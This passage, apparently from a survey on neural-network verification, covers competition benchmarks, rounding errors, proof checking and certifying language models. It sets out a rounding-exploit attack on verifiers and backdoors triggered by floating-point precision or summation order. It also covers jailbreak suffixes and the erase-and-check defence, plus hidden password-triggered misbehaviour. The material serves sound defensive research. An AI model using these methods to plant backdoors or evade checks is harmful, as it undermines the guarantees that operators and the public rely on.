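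### Why these shares don't describe deployed networks

The competition's organisers want to tell good verifiers apart, so the queries are not a random sample of what users might ask. α,β-CROWN's 94 percent success rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of queries about a network that it could settle in everyday use.

People who propose benchmarks often remove easy queries. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN could verify, so SuperSimple proved none of the benchmark's 200 queries, although it found as many counterexamples as the winner. On the malware benchmark, SuperSimple resolved 149 of 150 queries. The proposers of a benchmark of small vision transformers also removed images on which an attack succeeded. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains networks that a program rewrote to make them harder to verify without changing their function.

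In Challenging Certified Training, 18 of the 60 queries (30 percent) had timed out before the competition, compared with 5 percent of all 60,000 queries. α,β-CROWN resolved 38 of the 60 in the competition, which is about what one would expect from such a selection and is consistent with its much better record on the full set.

Other choices make the overall share look better. Almost a third of the queries are safeNLP queries on very small networks, and both leading tools resolved all of these. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, which favours networks that many tools can handle. Developers also see the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them.

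König's tests avoided this tuning by using default settings. On 2,500 CIFAR-10 queries, an earlier version of α,β-CROWN solved 1,828, while BaDNB, which wasn't entered in the 2022 competition, solved 2,332. Five tools without GPU support together solved 972 of the same queries, but there was no query that all five could solve. A user with one network may do better with a tool that suits that network than with the overall winner.

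### Other ways to report

For smoothed classifiers, researchers report how often the classifier abstains. This rate falls as the number of noisy samples rises, so papers should also give the number of samples and the error probability. Tables of certified accuracy count abstentions as failures, so they don't show whether the classifier was wrong or abstained.

Formal verifiers could report their bounds as well as the verdict. Suppose time runs out on the two-neuron example after the first CROWN bound, y ≥ 0.5 − x₁. The verdict would be "unknown", but the verifier has already shown that the minimum of y is at least −0.5. Running the network at (1, 1) gives 0.5, so the minimum lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A user could conclude from these bounds, but not from the verdict alone, that any violation is small.

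As with clipping, the bound still proves the property on the three-quarters of the square where x₁ is below 0.5. If the inputs are sensor readings, an operator could use the network there and switch to a backup system elsewhere. The location of the proved region is more useful than its percentage, because most real inputs might fall in the remaining quarter.

A certified accuracy at one radius can be misleading when robustness falls steeply. In the MNIST tests of Le and Cao, the average share of certified images was 81.6 percent at a radius of 0.006, 54.3 percent at 0.007 and 22.3 percent at 0.008. The share fell by more than half between the last two radii, which differ by only a quarter of one brightness level. A curve of certified accuracy against the radius shows this drop, which the average certified radius hides, and readers can find the value at whichever radius matters to them.

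Runtime curves show how many queries a tool has solved after each amount of time. A longer limit would resolve more cases if the curve is still rising at the limit, but probably won't help if it has been flat for a long time. Le and Cao chose a five-minute limit because α,β-CROWN solved few more queries after that point in the 2025 competition. But a curve from one set of networks may not apply to another. When Kaulen tested the six classifiers, he found enough queries that took between 100 and 1,000 seconds to include three from each network in the benchmark.

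*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* objects to reporting a single network per method for networks trained for certification. A single result depends on how the engineers chose to balance ordinary and certified accuracy. For example, of the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, the wide one has higher ordinary accuracy, while the other has higher certified accuracy.

The paper instead compares Pareto fronts, which contain the configurations for which no other configuration is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The researchers tuned every method with the same budget and found that recent progress was much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

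### Standards and aviation

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in guidance published in 2024, asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable throughout its intended operating conditions and robust in adverse ones. If verification times out for any of those conditions, that evidence is incomplete.

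On some aviation tasks, verifiers can already resolve every query. In 2026, seven tools resolved all 62 queries in the Collins Aerospace benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components, verifying 45 properties and finding the other 17 violated. But many of these properties cover only inputs near selected data points, so resolving every query doesn't mean covering every operating condition.

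### A sample report for one network

Ladner and colleagues give the accuracies and the number of timeouts for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. These figures are enough for a short but informative report. The other counts can be calculated from them if every query that didn't time out ended in a verdict.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | CNN-7, a convolutional network trained with MTL-IBP |
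| Property | The correct class wins everywhere within an l-infinity distance of 2/255 |
| Test inputs | 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Verifier | α,β-CROWN, standard configuration, 1,000 seconds per image |
| Misclassified without any change | 1,646 images |
| Classified correctly, but with a counterexample | 1,092 images |
| Verified | 6,604 images |
| Unresolved | 658 images, all timeouts |
| Robust accuracy on these images | Between 66.04 and 72.62 percent |
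| Robust accuracy on new images from the same source | Between about 65 and 73.5 percent, allowing for sampling error |

The four groups of images add up to 10,000, so a reader can see that none are missing. The report should name the software version and the hardware so that others can repeat the test, since a faster processor might resolve some of the 658 timeouts. The best lower bound on the margin for each of those images would show which ones were close to being certified. Results at a few other radii would show whether the results change sharply near 2/255.

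## When a certificate is wrong: rounding errors, software bugs and checkable proofs

A "verified" verdict can be false even if the method behind it is sound on paper, because computers round numbers and verifiers contain bugs like any other software. The phrase "the network" can refer to three different things here:

- the network in real arithmetic, which is a mathematical function of exact numbers
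- the executed network, which a particular machine computes with rounding at almost every step
- the verifier's model of the network, which usually involves rounding too

Soundness proofs usually connect the verifier's model to the network in real arithmetic, but users depend on the executed network.

The two-neuron example shows how these can come apart. Replace the constant 2.5 with 2, and require only that y ≥ 0. In real arithmetic the property holds on the whole square, because h₁ + h₂ is never more than 2. Now run the network in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits, on the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.25 × 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000007). Single-precision numbers are 2⁻²³ apart just above 1 and 2⁻²⁴ apart just below it, so the machine rounds both neurons:

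h₁ = 1 + x₂, which becomes 1 + 2⁻²³

h₂ = 1 − x₂, which becomes 1 − 2⁻²⁴

If the program subtracts the neurons one at a time, the property fails:

(2 − h₁) − h₂ = −2⁻²⁴

If it adds the neurons first, their sum of 2 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 2 and the property holds:

2 − (h₁ + h₂) = 0

In this second order, the output is never negative on the square. So the correct verdict for the executed network depends on the order of two operations, even though that order makes no difference in exact arithmetic.

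The rounding error here is about 0.00000006. The original network, with the constant 2.5, has a minimum output of 0.5, more than eight million times larger. With weights of ordinary size, rounding is mainly a risk for certificates whose margin is close to zero.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

An attacker can look for inputs with such tiny margins. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this to MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Their method has three steps:

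1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that the network is robust around it. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the neighbourhood where the margin is lowest. It is almost zero there.
3. Change that input at random by up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying inside the neighbourhood, until rounding errors make the executed network choose another class.

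The attack worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and with several methods of computing a convolution in the PyTorch software library. Each method rounds differently, so Jia and Rinard had to search for adversarial images separately for each one.

They also prove that images suitable for the first step exist for almost any classifier. Suppose a network is robust around one image of a class and misclassifies another. As the first image gradually changes into the second, the lowest margin in the neighbourhood of the changing image moves continuously from positive to negative, so it passes through arbitrarily small positive values.

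The result shows that a "verified" verdict from such a tool doesn't guarantee how the network will behave when it is run. It doesn't imply that certificates for ordinary photographs are often wrong, because the attacker here chooses the original image as well as the change.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes how Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked the verifier with a network that triggers numerical errors in its solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it misled MIPVerify and two other tools that use optimisation, but not DeepPoly, DeepZ or β-CROWN.

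### Backdoors that react to the machine

Szász and colleagues went on to show that a verifier can be right about the network in real arithmetic and still miss drastic failures of the executed one. They added backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, to an MNIST classifier. The trigger was the machine's arithmetic rather than anything in the image. One of their detectors is a neuron that computes

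2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, it gives 1. The backdoor changes the network's answers in only one of these precisions, and the classifier's accuracy was 98.11 percent in one and 0.11 percent in the other.

Other detectors react to the order of additions. The hardest to catch adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512. A machine that starts with ω instead rounds away each 1 and gets 0.

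Szász and colleagues ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which differed in software library, processor and the number of images processed at once. They also tested ten verifier configurations on every network, using 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images.

| Trigger | Environments where the backdoor was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
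|---|---|---|
| Precision | one of the two precisions, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to catch | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The order-sensitive network that was easiest to trigger had an accuracy of 0.11 percent in PyTorch on a graphics processor when it received one image at a time, and 98.11 percent when it received ten. The network that was hardest to trigger never malfunctioned in any tested environment. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still detect it, since nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use.

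The verifiers missed these backdoors even though many of them account for their own rounding. Interval methods can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which guarantees that the bounds contain the real-number result. The bounds are also guaranteed to contain the executed result if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network, but not if the order differs.

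Ordinary training doesn't produce weights like 2²⁴, so the backdoors matter most to people who accept networks from suppliers they don't trust. But ordinary networks are vulnerable too. Szász and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who created adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

One remedy is to fix the precision, rounding and order of arithmetic operations in deployment and make the verifier follow them exactly. This is difficult on parallel hardware, where the order can change from run to run. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard.

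A verifier doesn't need the exact worst case, however. A textbook bound on the rounding error of a sum of n numbers holds for every order. In single precision it is about

n × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of their absolute values)

For the hardest detector this bound is about 1,000, which is large enough to include the result of 0 that the verifiers missed. But such bounds are loose and grow from layer to layer. They also don't apply directly to fast convolution methods that calculate different sums.

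Another option is to verify the program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* takes this approach because the usual file formats for networks leave out details such as number types and numerical optimisations. General software verifiers can analyse these details, but they don't scale well to large networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding errors in certificates based on Lipschitz constants. Fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, would also make these errors easier to account for.

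### Which counterexamples count

Rounding also affects "violated" verdicts. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some counterexamples in that year's verification competition worked on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once requiring an exact violation when they ran the input themselves and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

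The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, so more "verified" verdicts counted as wrong. SobolBox, which bases its verdicts on sampled points, went from 55 wrong answers to 437, and the additional 382 were all "verified" verdicts. Four other tools also had more answers counted as wrong, although some of their proofs may have been correct for the property as written.

Applying a tolerance to the inputs enlarges the set being checked, which can change the result. Suppose the constant in the two-neuron example is 2.000001 and the property is y > 0. The minimum over the square is 0.000001, so the property holds. If a counterexample may exceed the input limits by 0.000001, then x₁ = 1.000001 is allowed and gives y = −0.000001. One tool could correctly prove the property while another returned a counterexample that is accepted only because of the tolerance.

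Ladner and colleagues describe the rule that replaced this in 2026. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the output:

| Output of the reference run | Points for the tool | Can it prove another tool wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | yes |
| Violates it only if 10⁻⁴ of tolerance is allowed | 10 | no |
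| Doesn't violate it even with the tolerance | −150 | no |

Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers to the same query, but tools no longer receive a penalty over a borderline counterexample. The organisers call the rule a compromise. Specifying the software for the reference run makes the verdicts reproducible, but that run also rounds numbers, so the verdicts can still be wrong in real arithmetic.

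### Tests with known answers

Comparing tools with each other can miss a false "verified" result. In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "verified" for every query it was given about a set of vision transformers. No tool found a counterexample for any of these queries, so the comparison showed no conflict. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Some benchmarks avoid this by using queries whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 of which can be satisfied. He turned each formula into a network with a single hidden layer, much like the networks in the proof of NP-completeness, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

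These networks look nothing like trained classifiers. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to contain hidden counterexamples. They took half of the examples in a synthetic dataset and, for each one, picked a random input in its neighbourhood and a random wrong label. They then trained the network with the conflicting aims of giving the wrong label at these planted inputs and resisting attacks everywhere else.

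The wrong label's score could be only slightly higher than the correct label's, because a large gap made the planted input easier for attacks to find. Training also reused attacks from recent rounds, since fixing the network against one attack often made it vulnerable to an earlier one. Finally, Zhou and colleagues discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. The other half of the examples have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that "violated" is always the right answer.

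The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It can show that a verifier is unsound, but a verifier that passes may still have bugs that the benchmark's networks don't trigger.

### Wrong answers in the competition

The table gives the number of penalised answers in the regular track, according to Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026. A dash means the tool didn't take part.

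| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bright, n2v and Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |

These numbers include both unsound results and "violated" verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. That kind of error is easy to detect, unlike a false "verified" verdict.

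The organisers don't yet score results against the known answers for SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, so a false "verified" can go unpenalised even on these benchmarks.

Vibecheck, the runner-up, was built in two months with Claude Code. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system, mostly Opus 4.8, wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. The tool combines established methods, such as zonotopes and optimised slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver that the developers think may be new.

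Vibecheck has no penalised answers. This is strong evidence that its 1,161 "violated" verdicts are correct, because the organisers ran every counterexample. For its 1,947 "verified" verdicts, the lack of penalties shows only that no other tool produced an exact counterexample. These verdicts were tested only on queries where another tool found a counterexample and Vibecheck didn't. There were at least 21 such queries, since α,β-CROWN reported 1,182 violations, and Vibecheck didn't return "verified" on any of them unless the counterexample was borderline.

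For many of the other queries, α,β-CROWN also returned "verified". This agreement is some evidence that the results are correct, but the two tools use similar methods and could share a mistake. Neither the agreement nor the absence of penalties shows that Vibecheck's code is free of bugs, and the same is true of hand-written tools.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A more direct solution is for the verifier to output a proof of each "verified" verdict that a separate program can check. Who or what wrote the verifier then matters much less.

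*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced checkable proofs for the verifier Marabou. Each proof is a tree that records how Marabou split ReLUs into cases, and each leaf contains a short argument that no counterexample exists in that case.

In the two-neuron example, with the original constant of 2.5, a counterexample to y > 0 would need h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. The tree has three leaves:

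| Leaf | Facts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | h₁ = 0, h₂ ≤ 2 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = 0 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |
| both active | h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ | h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2 |

Each leaf stores one multiplier for each equation. For the last leaf, both multipliers are 1. Adding the two equations cancels x₂, and the limit on x₁ then rules out any solution. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear problem of this kind has no solution. The tree also contains lemmas, such as h₂ ≤ 2, with their own justifications.

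The checker works through the tree as follows:

1. Start with the network's equations and the limits from the query.
2. At each split, confirm that the two branches cover both states of the same ReLU, and update the limits for each branch.
3. Check the lemmas.
4. At each leaf, multiply the equations by the stored numbers, add them up and confirm the contradiction.

The checker accepts the proof only if every step succeeds. It never searches or divides numbers, so it is much simpler than a verifier and less prone to rounding errors. If a rounding error led the verifier to a false contradiction, the check fails at that leaf and the user gets a warning. A slower, more precise solver can then handle that case alone.

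The checker could have bugs too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes early work on a version in Imandra, a theorem prover that can calculate with exact numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues completed a checker and formally proved it correct.

### The cost of proofs

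A counterexample is a short proof that a property is violated, but a proof that a property holds can be very long. Unless NP = coNP, which is an open question, some true properties have no polynomial-size proof.

Reluplex made 1.5 million splits to verify φ1 on 41 ACAS Xu networks, or roughly 37,000 per network. A tree with that many splits has about as many leaves, and each leaf could need a multiplier for each of more than 300 equations. A proof for one network could therefore contain up to 11 million numbers, not counting lemmas.

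Verifiers often store lemmas that the final proof never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes these, then looks for ways to make further lemmas unnecessary. Its best algorithm reduced proof size by 37 to 82 percent on average, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30 to 88 percent.

The fastest verifiers rely on simplifications that proof-producing tools have not supported. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, split the task in two. An existing tool proves the property for a simplified network, and a new kind of proof shows that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. They describe this work as preliminary.

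Proof assistants can also check results from faster tools. TorchLean, a project that uses the proof assistant Lean, can import data from the leaves of α,β-CROWN's search. Its guide, *Verification*, stresses that running an external tool proves nothing by itself. Lean has to check the imported data against a precise mathematical statement.

Researchers can also prove the verifier's code correct once instead of checking each verdict. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides up the input set, proving that it always finishes and divides the set correctly. But VERAPAK lets users swap in different routines to examine the pieces, and the proof doesn't cover those.

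In both 2025 and 2026, the competition's organisers named requiring proofs for "verified" verdicts as a long-term goal. For now, most verdicts in the results tables have no accompanying proof.

### What a checked proof leaves to trust

A Marabou proof starts from a list of equations and bounds. The checker confirms that the conclusion follows from them, but not that they match the network file or the intended property. Translating the file and property into this list can introduce errors. Before VNN-LIB 2.0, each competition tool had its own program for reading specifications, and these programs differed in subtle ways.

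Users must also trust the checker, the theorem prover behind it and the computer that runs them. The checker and prover are still much less software than a full verifier with its solvers and GPU code, and others can write independent checkers for the same proofs.

Even a correct proof in exact arithmetic applies only to the network computed without rounding. To extend it to the executed network, engineers need a bound on how much rounding can change the output on their hardware and software, and a proof that the margin exceeds that bound. For example, if rounding can change the output of the original two-neuron network by at most 0.001, a proof that y > 0.001 is enough. The true minimum of y is 0.5, well above that threshold.

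## What can be certified about large models and whole systems

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). Large language models have billions. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle, as these results for α,β-CROWN from Ladner and colleagues show:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Verified | Violated | No answer |
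|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

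The vision transformers have the largest share of unresolved queries, although none has more than 76,000 parameters. One reason is the width of the input set. The generators and lattice networks have so few inputs that a verifier can split the whole set into small pieces and bound each one, and some VGGNet-16 properties let only one pixel change. The other reason is the number of unstable neurons, which can be small even in a large network if the input set is narrow.

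Memory also limits what can be certified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways to split a verifier across two graphics processors. Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the calculations. It cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor for a network with 262,144 neurons in one hidden layer, but it loosened the bounds in deeper networks. Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights, and each processor assembles a layer's full matrix just before using it. This cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks and gave the same bounds as a single processor. It also completed a proof for a large CIFAR-100 network.

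Extra memory doesn't tighten a loose relaxation, however, and transformers are hard to relax tightly.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. In an attention layer, each token computes a score for every token it can draw on. Softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

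The layer then averages the tokens' values vᵢ with these weights, which gives Σ pᵢvᵢ.

Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and each score lies between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.06 and 0.79. If a verifier treats the weights as independent, its upper bound on the average is 0.79 × 1 + 0.79 × 2, or about 2.36. The true average can't exceed 2, because the weights must add up to 1.

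*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find the exact maximum. It always occurs when each score is at either the top or the bottom of its interval. If the tokens are sorted by value, those above some cut-off take their highest possible scores and the rest take their lowest. In the example, raising only the third score gives 1.68, and raising the second and third gives 1.40, so the maximum is 1.68. With 1,000 tokens, this leaves about 1,000 candidates to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. On small attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method matched or beat α-CROWN and branch and bound in much less time.

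They also prove that no sound bound based on the score intervals alone can be tighter. A tighter bound has to use the relations between scores, or between scores and values. If the three scores in the example always change by the same amount, the weights stay fixed and the average is exactly 1, but the intervals still allow 1.68.

The scores are also hard to bound tightly, because each is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. The error of a linear relaxation of a product grows with the ranges of both quantities, so doubling both ranges makes the error four times as large. This error widens the ranges that the next layer starts from.

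The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and use batch normalisation, which is linear after training, instead of the usual layer normalisation. Even with these simplifications, at an l-infinity radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN verified only 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

The tool ACT reported all 200 benchmark instances as verified. No other tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten penalised answers on other benchmarks, and in 2023 Marabou's perfect score on vision transformers turned out to be unsound. ACT's 200 results therefore need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

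### Sets of prompts

Changing a prompt by a tiny numerical amount doesn't produce another prompt, so researchers define sets of text inputs in other ways, such as taking every version of a text that can be made by replacing words with substitutes from a fixed list. If each word of a 50-word review has five substitutes, the set has 6⁵⁰ members, or about 8 × 10³⁸. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) enclosed the possible embeddings of each word in a box, so that one calculation covers all the combinations, and trained networks on the resulting interval bounds. Under a search for harmful substitutions, their networks classified 75 percent of film reviews correctly, compared with 8 percent for ordinary networks. Such a certificate still assumes that every listed substitute preserves the true label.

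The safeNLP benchmark uses boxes around paraphrases instead. The competition's tools proved 418 of its 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662, although the designers had trained the networks against attacks inside such boxes. These counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

### A deterministic certificate for added tokens

Attackers can sometimes get a language model to answer a harmful request by adding a string of odd-looking tokens to it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of length 20. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, cover all of them without analysing the inside of a network. Their method, erase-and-check, needs a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe:

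1. Choose the longest suffix to defend against, such as 20 tokens.
2. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
3. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to the last 20.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful.

If an attacker adds 12 tokens to a harmful request that the filter recognises, deleting them restores the original request, so the method rejects the prompt whatever the tokens were. The guaranteed detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate on harmful prompts. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that rate was above 90 percent on the test prompts.

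If the filter recognises a harmful prompt, the certificate guarantees that no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get that prompt past the check. It does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses, or an attacker who rewords the request.

Each extra check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly rejected 1 percent of harmless texts, and its errors on the 21 versions were independent, the method would reject 19 percent of harmless prompts. Real errors overlap a great deal, so the actual rate is lower. Defending against tokens inserted anywhere requires far more checks. If a received prompt has 30 tokens, and up to three of them may have been inserted, there are 4,526 versions to check.

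### A statistical certificate for a distribution of prompts

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) certify a language model's behaviour over a distribution of prompts. They draw a random prefix, put it in front of several prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and check whether the model's answers show bias between the groups. The prefixes can be random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts that get models to ignore their safety training), or slightly altered jailbreaks.

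Repeating this with independent prefixes gives the number of unbiased results, which the Clopper–Pearson method turns into bounds on the probability of an unbiased result. With 95 percent confidence, that probability is between 78 and 97 percent if 45 of 50 draws are unbiased, and at least 93 percent if all 50 are.

The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on models of any size, including those whose weights are secret. Its bounds cover one set of prompts, one distribution of prefixes and one way of detecting bias. If the program that checks the answers for bias makes mistakes, the bounds describe that program's output rather than actual bias. The bounds also don't apply to an attacker who chooses the worst prefix instead of drawing one at random.

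### Measuring consistency directly

Researchers can also test directly whether a model's answers stay correct by asking each question several times and in slightly different forms. If a model had a 97 percent chance of answering each version correctly and its errors were independent, it would answer all of five versions correctly only 86 percent of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, so the actual drop is smaller.

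Such a test resembles local robustness, with a question and its variants as the neighbourhood, but it checks only a few members of each neighbourhood. If a question counts as correct only when the model answers every tested variant correctly, adding variants can lower the score but never raise it. Like accuracy under attack, the score is therefore an upper bound on how many of the tested questions the model gets right in every form, and it guarantees nothing about untested variants.

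### Proofs that use a model's internal structure

A proof can be much shorter if its author knows how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained tiny transformers to output the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The longest proof runs the network on all of them, which quickly becomes impossible for longer lists.

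The shorter proofs use the fact that the network's attention layer gives most of the weight to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A proof can separately bound how much weight the smaller numbers get and how much error that weight can cause, without checking every list.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee lower accuracy, but proofs based on a more faithful account of the network's mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that looked like noise. A short proof has to assume the worst about each such part, and the resulting errors add up. Larger networks have many more layers in which these errors can accumulate.

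Another approach is to prove that a small part of a network behaves like the whole. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for circuits in image classifiers. Let f be the full network and f_C the version that keeps only circuit C and fixes every other part at a constant value. The circuit is input-robust with tolerance δ if

for all x in X: ‖f_C(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where X is a union of neighbourhoods around chosen images. To check this, a verifier runs the network and the circuit side by side on the same input. A second property, patching robustness, keeps the input fixed and lets the other parts take any values that they could take on a whole set of inputs. This matters because a circuit may match the network only for one convenient choice of constants.

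People usually want the smallest such circuit, but "smallest" has several meanings. The paper gives the example of a network that combines the outputs of six parts with exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first part computes x₂, and the second and third both compute x₁. Together, these three give x₂, the same as the full network. Removing any one of them changes the result, but removing both the second and third doesn't, because they cancel out. The three-part circuit is therefore minimal in the sense that no single part can be removed, but it is three times as large as it needs to be.

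Stronger forms of minimality need more verification queries. For a network with 1,000 parts, finding a circuit with at least one indispensable part takes about ten queries, while finding one in which every part is indispensable can take on the order of a million. A proved circuit guarantees close agreement with the network on the stated inputs, but not that the network's answers are right or that a person has understood the circuit correctly.

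### Estimating rare outputs without a proof

Some outputs are too rare to find by sampling and come from models too large to verify. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways of estimating how often a small transformer produces a particular token on random inputs. Wu and Hilton used about four billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each method only the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

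Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q that makes the rare token more common, and then corrects for the change. If D is the original distribution, each input x that produces the token counts as

D(x) / Q(x)

The average of these weights, with zero for inputs that don't produce the token, is an unbiased estimate of the true probability. But if Q misses some of the inputs that matter, a finite sample will usually give an estimate that is far too low.

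Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. It fits a distribution to the network's internal values or scores on ordinary inputs and estimates the probability from the tail. Suppose the top token's score exceeds the rare token's by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If this difference followed a normal distribution, it would fall below zero about three times in ten million, but the real tail isn't guaranteed to have this shape.

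Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in the experiments, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop extrapolation, because a model might misbehave only on inputs that no search can find, such as those containing a secret password.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to deployed models. It measures how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how high the probability would be for the worst prompts in a set up to 1,000 times as large. The method relies on extreme value theory, as CLEVER did, and Goodfellow's objection applies here too because the forecast is an estimate, not a bound.

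### Networks that steer a machine

A controller can give acceptable commands at every moment and still cause an accident, because each command changes the network's next input. Safety is then a property of whole trajectories. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on such properties. One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and tells a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder at each of ten one-second steps. For one initial rate of descent, the tools proved this when the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found violations with the same networks when the pilot always chose the worst.

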